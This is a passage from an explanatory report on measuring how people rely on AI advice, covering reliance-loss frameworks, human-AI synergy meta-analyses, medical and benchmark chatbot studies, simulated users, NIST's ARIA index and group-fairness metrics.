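All these measures judge each decision by its outcome. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time on one type of application, and the officer knows nothing more. Following it every time is the best he can do, yet one in twenty of those decisions will count as over-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition confuses following the system too often or too seldom overall with following it in the wrong cases.

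To separate them, they compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the case, and then chooses one of the two answers. The comparison needs four scores:

- the baseline, from always using whichever adviser, person or system, is better on average
- the benchmark, from the ideal decision-maker's choices
- the restricted benchmark, from an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the system in the same share of disagreements as the person did, but can pick the best cases for it
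- the person's actual score.

Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the restricted benchmark, and discrimination loss is the restricted benchmark minus the actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, so a loss of 1 equals the most that the ideal decision-maker could gain by combining the two answers.

We first assume that the ideal decision-maker in the loan officer example always knows who is right. Always following the software gives the baseline score of 900. The benchmark is 970, since only the 30 shared mistakes remain. The ideal decision-maker would follow the software in 170 of the 240 disagreements (71%), but the officer did so in only 147 (61%). The best possible score from following it 147 times is 947, but he scored 891. He therefore loses 23 cases by relying on the software too little and 56 by relying on it at the wrong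 times. Divided by the 70 cases between baseline and benchmark, these losses are 0.33 and 0.80.

The officer under-relies on the software by this definition, but over-reliance was his worse fault by two of the three rates in the earlier table. Guo and colleagues describe the same contradiction in published studies. People given the system's advice do worse than the system alone, which suggests that they follow it too rarely, yet most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice.

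The size of each loss depends on what the ideal decision-maker can know. Nobody can always know who is right, so suppose the only clue is the applicant's type of work. Of the 240 disagreements, 180 concern employees, and the software is right in 150 of them. The other 60 concern self-employed people, whose businesses the officer understands better, and the software is right in only 20. The best rule is to follow the software for employees and the officer for the self-employed, which gives 920 right answers. Someone who switches to the software's answer in only 147 cases, all of them employees, can expect 898. The officer now loses 22 cases by relying too little and only 7 by choosing badly which recommendations to follow. His behaviour is the same in both calculations, but in the first he needs help telling good recommendations from bad, and in the second he mostly needs to follow the software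 more often.

Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating the benchmark in two ways. The first assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known every pattern in the data. The second groups similar cases and assumes the decision-maker learns only from the groups. The true benchmark should lie between the two results. They applied the framework to three earlier experiments and report that both versions of the benchmark supported their conclusions.

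In the first study, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with the help of a classifier that was much more accurate than they were. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own opinions. Telling people how accurate the classifier was worked better than showing them a heatmap of influential words. In the framework's terms, this was because discrimination loss was smaller, while reliance loss was similar.

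In the second reanalysis, Guo and colleagues revisited a study in which Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and an AI adviser of comparable ability. Explanations did not help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this was because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering people's general trust in the AI would have addressed only the small loss from following it too often.

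In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and others saw the algorithm's from the start. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Reliance measured with the two-step method may therefore look better than it would in a workplace where people see the advice immediately.

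The framework assumes that people choose one of two answers, so it doesn't cover a house valuation that falls between the officer's figure and the software's. A high discrimination loss can mean that people misjudge either the system or themselves, and these problems call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues also accept that any practical change is likely to affect both losses.

### What 22 studies measured

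Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The most common measures were final accuracy (16 studies), over-reliance (13), RAIR (10) and RSR (9). Only eight studies measured under-reliance. If a study reports only over-reliance, any change that discourages people from using the system can look like an improvement.

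Twenty of the studies used the two-step procedure, at least in part. Twenty relied on lay people or online workers, with an average of 309 participants, and about half of the studies acknowledged this as a limitation. In seven, the AI was simulated. The measures apply equally well to experts, but the results may not, because a radiologist has more knowledge with which to reject a bad recommendation, and more to lose by accepting it, than someone paid a few cents to classify birds.

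Of the studies that tested remedies, seven reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Making people think before they accept an answer helped in some experiments, as did offering a second opinion. Explanations that pointed to influential features or to similar examples mostly made no difference.

Earlier results were mixed even for a single kind of explanation. Schemmer and colleagues list five studies that, like their own experiment, highlighted the features behind each recommendation. Two found that the highlighting improved reliance, two found that it made reliance worse, and one found no effect.

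Separate measures can explain some of the disagreement. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, and it was unclear whether people were better or worse off on balance. An average of the two scores might have shown no effect. The gain in RAIR matters more when a system is usually right, unless its rare mistakes are very harmful, in which case the loss in RSR matters more.

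An improvement in a combined score can be just as misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations written in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. One would expect the same overall gain if explanations made people more likely to follow advice, right or wrong, and most of the advice was right. In Guo and colleagues' terms, that could reduce reliance loss without making people better at discriminating.

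Nearly all these experiments also use tasks with one right answer, where the person either takes the advice or doesn't. Raees and Papangelis note that tasks done with generative AI seldom have this form. If a loan officer asks a chatbot to draft a credit report, then keeps two paragraphs, rewrites a third and deletes a fourth, he has no initial answer to compare with the final one, and the report as a whole is neither right nor wrong. An evaluator could still apply RAIR and RSR to individual facts in the draft, such as the applicant's income, if the officer wrote down his own figures before seeing the draft.

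## Do scores obtained without people predict results with people?

In the 1,000-case example, the loan officer was right 80% of the time alone, his software was right 90% of the time alone, and together they were right 89.1% of the time. A bank could describe this as a gain of about nine points over the officer or a loss of about one point against the software, so researchers compare joint performance with both. They call the result augmentation if the person and the system together do better than the person alone, and synergy if they do better than either would alone. The officer and his software achieved augmentation but not synergy.

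Augmentation is a poor measure of what the person contributes. If the officer approved every recommendation without reading it, he would score 90%, ten points above his own judgement. Augmentation is still the right test when a person has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons and the bank only needs to know whether the software helps. If the software could act alone, the bank should look for synergy, because without it the officer's involvement doesn't improve accuracy.

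### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. Many tested several conditions, which gave 370 results in all. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

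On average across the experiments, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The size of this loss depended heavily on the task and on whether people or AI did better alone.

| Results included | *g* against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
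| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Comparing a person-system pair with the better of their two separate measured scores slightly biases the comparison against the pair. Suppose the person, the system and the pair are all truly 80% accurate, and each is tested on 100 cases. If the person's and system's errors are independent, the higher of their two scores will be about 82% on average by chance, so the pair will appear about two points worse. This bias could explain a little of the overall deficit, but hardly a gap as wide as the one between the second and third rows.

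Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the system at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. They cite a study that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was four points below the AI alone. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

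Alternatively, people may have had little to add on hotel reviews because many of their right answers were lucky guesses, as Guo and colleagues found for a similar study. Under either explanation, synergy should become rarer as systems improve, because the system will more often outperform the person.

Only 34 results cover creative work, and their average gain could be due to chance. Yet drafting and rewriting are now among the main uses of AI. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI fixed parts of the work in advance. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected synergy.

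People can still be right where a more accurate system is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared AI with committees of people on 3,957 items from eight datasets of safety-related tasks. The AI was right on 65.3% of the items. On another 12.7%, it was wrong but the committee, working without AI, was right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore score 78.0%, although part of that gain is again luck. The researchers tried both sending each item to either the AI or people and giving people AI assistance. Neither method consistently achieved the gain, and people with assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

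### Would people do better with practice?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyze the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed. They argue that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

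Average synergy was slightly positive with feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly negative without it (*g* = −0.17), though neither was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with a *g* of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This may be because people have to see how often an explanation accompanies a right answer before they can use the explanation to judge the advice.

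The figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its interval is −0.18 to 0.48. No study gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other characteristics of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They still want experiments that deliberately vary feedback.

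Even if feedback produces synergy, many workplaces can't provide it after each decision. A loan officer learns years later whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether the applicants he turned down would have repaid. An experiment with instant feedback would overstate how well he will do at work, unless the bank trains him on old cases first.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

In most of these experiments, the experimenter gave the case directly to the system. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has to describe the case first, a step that stand-alone tests leave out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) measured how much this step matters. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to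 calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in the scenarios, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Some could consult one of three language models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The table gives the share of cases in which the model or the participant named at least one relevant condition.

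| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

When given the whole scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants did so about 43% of the time with or without a model, compared with 20% for random guessing. Using a model therefore did not improve participants' results on either question, although the models alone did better than the participants on both.

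In conversation, the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often than when given the full scenario, partly because people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently to similar descriptions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

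Some participants also failed to use a right answer the model had given them. At least half of the participants who named no relevant condition had been in a conversation where the model mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

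The researchers also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, selected from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were almost unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario that fewer than 20% of its users got right.

The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully, or less. The participants' lack of medical training may also matter. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students in which those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, and those without one in 32.4%. Medical students know which findings a diagnosis depends on, so they may give a model better information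 and choose better among its suggestions. However, Bean and colleagues cite a study in which even radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

The medical study compared participants' answers about its scenarios with scores on different exam questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a closer comparison by using the same questions throughout. The 396 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some by themselves and others after chatting with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

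Multiple-choice benchmarks usually require the model to reply with a single letter. Accuracy measured this way differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. When the researchers let the model answer freely and then extracted its choice, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the gap therefore came from an unrealistic test format, which is easy to fix.

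The remaining gap could change which model a company buys. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models answered freely and alone. When people used the models, its lead was nine points if they went straight to the chatbot and five if they tried the question themselves first. A company might reject a 25-point loss in accuracy but accept a five-point loss for a model small enough to run on a phone.

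The gap narrowed because people often caught Llama's mistakes and often gave GPT-4o a worse question than the one in the benchmark. Only 34% of conversations followed the course assumed in benchmark testing, with the user entering the question almost word for word, the model answering and the user submitting that answer. In some of the others, users asked a related question or left out a number that the problem needed.

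Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which people got a question wrong with GPT-4o's help, even though the model always got it right alone. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of the failures occurred before the user had a right answer to accept or reject, whereas in the medical study at least half occurred afterwards. An evaluator who records only the final answer can't tell these failures apart, and they need different remedies. A model that asks for missing details would help with ChatBench's questions, while a patient who has received three possible diagnoses needs help choosing between them.

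People did better overall with the chatbots. When they tried a question first, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the model's help and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. But the model's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of people's accuracy with its help on individual questions. The correlation between the two was about 0.45, and it would have been around 0.9 if having a person use the model made no difference.

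Both studies used models from 2024, which today's models far surpass, and apparently nobody has repeated either study with current models. The sizes of the gaps are therefore out of date, but the reasons for them, such as people leaving out symptoms, do not depend on how much the model knows. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will bring better results with users or only a wider gap between the two.

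### Can simulated users replace people?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a second language model to simulate the user. Rabanser and colleagues tested their agents on τ-bench, which simulates airline customers this way. The practice affects scores even for agents that act alone, because they still depend on information from the simulated customers.

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated patients in 300 conversations. The simulation reproduced only part of the drop in accuracy seen with people. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, simulated patients in 60.7%, and real participants in less than 34.5%. The scenarios that were difficult for simulated patients were not the ones that were difficult for people. In choosing a course of action, simulated patients were slightly more accurate than the models alone. Their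 choices also varied far too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

A likely reason is that simulated users are easier to help than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The simulators gave complete information at the start and seldom showed genuine uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tried another approach instead of objecting. A simulated patient that behaves this way won't forget to mention a symptom the diagnosis depends on, as a real patient might.

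Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons, covering conversational behaviour, task results and satisfaction ratings, into an index of simulator realism from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Simulators also rated the agent too favourably. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

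The choice of simulator can change an agent's score as well. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

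People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had always completed. Averaged over the levels, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with American participants. The differences at some levels were much larger. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never in simulation. On tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

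Some of this mismatch is probably due to chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so it would have done better on some of the "hardest" tasks in further simulated runs too. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by grading each task's difficulty over all their simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, success rates differed from those with people by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 15 in Seshadri and colleagues' American sample. Success rates with separate groups of people differed from each other by 8 points. The best simulators may therefore predict success rates for groups of tasks fairly well, even though they talk and give ratings differently from people.

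Scores obtained without people predict results with people less accurately for some groups of people than for others. Seshadri and colleagues found an average mismatch between the two of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Training a simulator on real conversations helps its results match those of real users. Chang and colleagues trained one on conversations about 237 of their questions and tested it on the others. The first two columns show how closely the simulator's accuracy on each question correlated with that of real users, and the last two show the average difference between them in percentage points.

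| Prediction based on | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Difference, GPT-4o | Difference, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 | 20 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 | 23 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 | 17 |

Before training, the simulator rarely made the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how well they would do. Its scores correlated less with results from people than scores from testing the model alone did. Training improved the simulator on every measure, but for Llama its correlation was only slightly higher than that of the model's own score (0.65 against 0.61). A typical error of 15 points on a single question is large, although errors in both directions partly cancel in an average over many questions. The simulator might not work for other tasks, since its training and test questions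 came from the same three subjects.

### One application, three kinds of test

NIST has tested the same applications with and without people in a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). As Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning a trip. Each application went through three kinds of test:

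- Model testing used a fixed list of prompts.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by suggesting a recipe with an ingredient the user was allergic to.
- In field testing, ordinary users planned a meal or trip of their own, or asked about a series they wanted to watch, and then filled in a questionnaire.

NIST combines the results in its contextual robustness index. "Contextual" refers to whether an application maintains its performance in varied real settings and meets the expectations of the people who use it there. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable. NIST (2025) gives example results for three applications but warns against comparing them, because each application does a different task. Scores in this table can therefore be compared only within a row.

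| Application | Fixed prompts | Human attackers | Ordinary users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Testing with fixed prompts made the travel planner look much safer than testing with ordinary users did, and the meal planner look much more dangerous. These errors go in opposite directions, so no single correction could turn the fixed-prompt scores into the scores with users.

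Some of the difference could come from what the scores included. Annotators, trained staff who read the conversations and labelled problems, used more categories for field tests than for fixed prompts, and only the field tests included users' opinions. But five categories appear in both, including guardrail violations (broken rules) and out-of-date information. Averaging only those five leaves the same contrast. The travel planner scores 0.72 with fixed prompts and 2.13 with users, while the meal planner scores 6.30 with fixed prompts and 2.84 with users.

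In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed problems that annotators saw, the application may handle isolated, automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not have resembled ordinary use. Users missing problems can't be the main reason, because the annotators' labels also show far less risk in the field tests.

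The prompts are a more likely cause. The meal planner had only eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. One asked for them "the more raw, the better", and several began as if replying to an earlier answer. Even people who were trying to break the meal planner's rules produced a lower risk score than these eight prompts did. The travel planner had five prompts and the television guide three. The tests with people were also small, with 51 attackers and 19 ordinary users in all.

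The annotators' labels are also uncertain. Before NIST calibrated the labels, annotators made 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 of them (15%) they answered that they couldn't tell.

### How the index combines its scores

The index is an example of what Greenberg and colleagues call a measurement tree, in which each score summarises the scores below it. A reader who sees a high overall risk can follow it down to the test and the question responsible. The scores combine in five steps:

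1. Every questionnaire answer or annotator's label becomes a number from 0 to 10. If a user rates an application 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, for example, the risk score is 1.67.
2. The scores for each question or label are combined across conversations.
3. The results are combined separately for annotators and for users. Annotators' scores are averaged, while ordinary users' scores are summarised by their median.
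4. The annotators' score and the users' score are averaged to give a score for each kind of test. Fixed prompts have only an annotators' score.
5. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores.

In the travel planner's field test, the annotators' score was 3.06 and the users' score was 1.67, for an average of 2.36. The planner's overall score was the highest of its three test scores, 2.88, which came from the test with attackers.

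Small choices in the tree can change the scores a great deal. The television guide's users gave it risk scores of 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. The tree uses the median, 5.00, so the favourable answers about accuracy and spoilers had no effect. Using the mean, 3.33, would lower the field-test score from 4.29 to 3.46, and the overall score to 3.55, which is the attackers' score. A risk score of 5.00 also corresponds to a rating of 4 out of 7, the midpoint of the scale, so part of the measured risk reflects lukewarm opinions.

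Using the highest test score as the overall score is cautious, because a good result with fixed prompts can't offset a bad one with users. It also lets the least reliable test determine the overall score. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from eight prompts, and it would have been the same even if every ordinary user had rated the application perfect. NIST's published scores include no margins of error, so readers can't tell how much a different list of prompts might have changed them. NIST is developing ways to include this uncertainty, and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

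## Bias in the system's outputs and in the final decisions

A system, or the people using it, can perform well on average and still do worse for one group than for another. Evaluators check for this by computing the same rate separately for each group. They can do this for the system's outputs and for the decisions people make after seeing those outputs, and the two comparisons may give different results.

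### Measures that compare groups

Suppose software screens 100 job applicants from each of two groups and selects 30 from the first and 40 from the second. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so their difference is 0.10 and their ratio is 0.75. Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity or statistical parity.

The best-known threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 American employment guidelines. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). The software's ratio of 0.75 is below this threshold.

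The rule has lost much of its official backing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rested on an unconstitutional reading of the law. On 8 December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, voted 2–1 to rescind them, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the EU's AI Act gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is unacceptable, so it offers no replacement threshold.

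The four-fifths rule is crude even as a rule of thumb. The same software selects 30% of one group and 40% of the other, a ratio of 0.75, which fails, but the ratio of its rejection rates, 60% and 70%, is 0.86, which would pass. Selection rates of 3% and 4% also give a ratio of 0.75, although they differ by only one percentage point. Even if both groups had the same 35% chance of selection, the numbers selected from samples of 100 per group would differ by ten or more about one time in six by chance.

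Selection rates ignore who is qualified. The other common measures compare outputs with the ground truth.

| Rate, computed for each group | Formula |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | people selected / all people |
| False positive rate | false positives / (false positives + true negatives) |
| False negative rate | false negatives / (false negatives + true positives) |
| Positive predictive value | true positives / (true positives + false positives) |
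| Outcome rate at score *s* | people with score *s* who turn out positive / all people with score *s* |

Equalised odds, also called equal error rates, means that both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Predictive parity means that both groups have the same positive predictive value, so a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group. Calibration within groups means that the outcome rate at every score *s* equals *s* in each group.

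Like the loan officer's bank, an employer never learns how the people it turned away would have done, so it can compute selection rates from its own records but usually not false negative rates.

The result of a bias audit also depends on which groups it compares. Suppose software selects 40% of men and 20% of women from one ethnic group, and 20% of men and 40% of women from another. If the four groups are equally large, the selection rate is 30% for men, for women and for each ethnic group, so an audit that checks sex and ethnicity separately would find no difference. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof by Kearns and colleagues that auditing a few subgroups can miss unfairness to others.

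### Why the measures conflict

The X-ray software's error rates were the same where tuberculosis was rare as where it was common, but its flags were right much less often where it was rare. For two groups of patients with different rates of illness, it would therefore have equal error rates but not predictive parity.

Now suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again. The base rate, the share of defendants who are arrested again, is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second. The table compares two versions of the software that differ only in how they treat the second group.

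| | First group | Second group, version 1 | Second group, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

Version 1 has predictive parity, but people in the first group who will not be arrested again are four times as likely to be flagged. Version 2 has equal error rates, but a flag means much less for the second group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that links these quantities. If *p* is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

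FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is right.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct in the data, which came from Broward County in Florida, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants.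 Their false negative rate was lower, which widened the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They asked for calibration within groups and also for balance, meaning that people with the same outcome get the same average score in both groups. Let *x* be the average score of people who are arrested again and *y* the average score of the rest. A group's average score is then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, and calibration requires this to equal *p*. Rearranging gives

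*y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*).

If this holds for two different values of *p*, then 1 − *x* + *y* must be 0, so *y* is 0 and *x* is 1. Everyone who will be arrested again then has a score of 1, and everyone else has 0. Calibration and balance are therefore compatible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof applies whether a judge or software produces the scores.

### Replies to the impossibility results

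One reply is that exact equality isn't necessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values to differ between groups by up to five percentage points. This made many combinations possible, even when base rates were almost 20 points apart.

The results on real data were less uniform. In data on New Yorkers' travel times, base rates for racial groups differed by up to 20.6 points, yet the conditions could all hold if the selection covered between 5% and 55% of people. In results from a Ukrainian-language exam, the base rates for girls and boys were only 6.4 points apart (4.3% and 10.7%), and no selection met the conditions. When an outcome is rare, a small difference in percentage points can be a large ratio. Bell and colleagues used the true outcomes to search for suitable selections, so their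 experiments prove that such selections exist but do not show that a model could find them in advance.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026) quantify this conflict in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. They add up two kinds of unfairness, miscalibration within groups and gaps in average score between people with the same outcome, weighting each by the number of people it affects. If the scores are calibrated across the whole population, the total equals the Brier score multiplied by the difference between a group's share of positive cases and its share of negative ones.

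In version 1 of the court software, the first group makes up 71% of the people arrested again and 38% of the others, a difference of 0.33. If the software scores everyone it flags 0.80 and everyone else 0.11, its Brier score is 0.118 and the total is 0.039. Halving the Brier score would halve the total. An adjustment that leaves the Brier score unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another. The total can also understate the unfairness, because unfairness against a group on one measure can cancel unfairness in its favour on another.

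A more radical reply is that most of these measures don't define fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven of them and argues that only calibration could be a necessary condition for fairness. In the paper's example, each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and software predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. This method is plainly fair, and no one could predict more accurately.

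Suppose that in one room half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, while in a second room the figures are 60% and 40%. The base rate of heads is 50% in both rooms. Yet among people whose coins land tails, the software wrongly predicts heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second.

Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that a prediction is unfair, although Hedden accepts that they may be evidence of unfairness. Nobody could have predicted the coins better, but one group of people may be harder to predict because a bank collected worse data about it, which the bank could fix. Calibration is also disputed as a test of fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we don't treat a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias.

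The conditions can also be applied at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the scores to be calibrated but require equal error rates only of the yes-or-no classifications that follow. They also specify when suitable scores exist. Their approach fits advising systems, where the software produces the score and a person makes the decision.

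If a decision-maker can equalise only one error rate across groups, the choice should depend on what happens to people who are flagged. When a flag means a longer sentence, a false positive harms someone who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are instead used to decide who gets help, and then missing someone who needs it is the more serious mistake.

### Bias tests for language models

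A language model can write anything, so evaluators first have to turn its answers into something they can count. Question sets do this with multiple choice. A question might describe a man and a woman who applied for the same engineering job, then ask which of them is bad at mathematics. The text doesn't settle the matter, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A common bias score is

2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person) − 1.

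The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the model follows and contradicts the stereotype equally often. If a model wrongly names someone in 20 of 100 questions, and 15 of those answers fit the stereotype, it scores 0.5. Multiplying this by the error rate of 0.2 gives 0.1, which reflects how seldom the model guesses.

A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will seem biased towards whichever side the question favours, so *BiasLab* (2026) frames each of its workplace topics in two ways. It tests preferences on disputed questions rather than treatment of groups. Every model it tested preferred AI-assisted hiring, so an employer deciding whether to adopt such a tool should not rely on a model's opinion.

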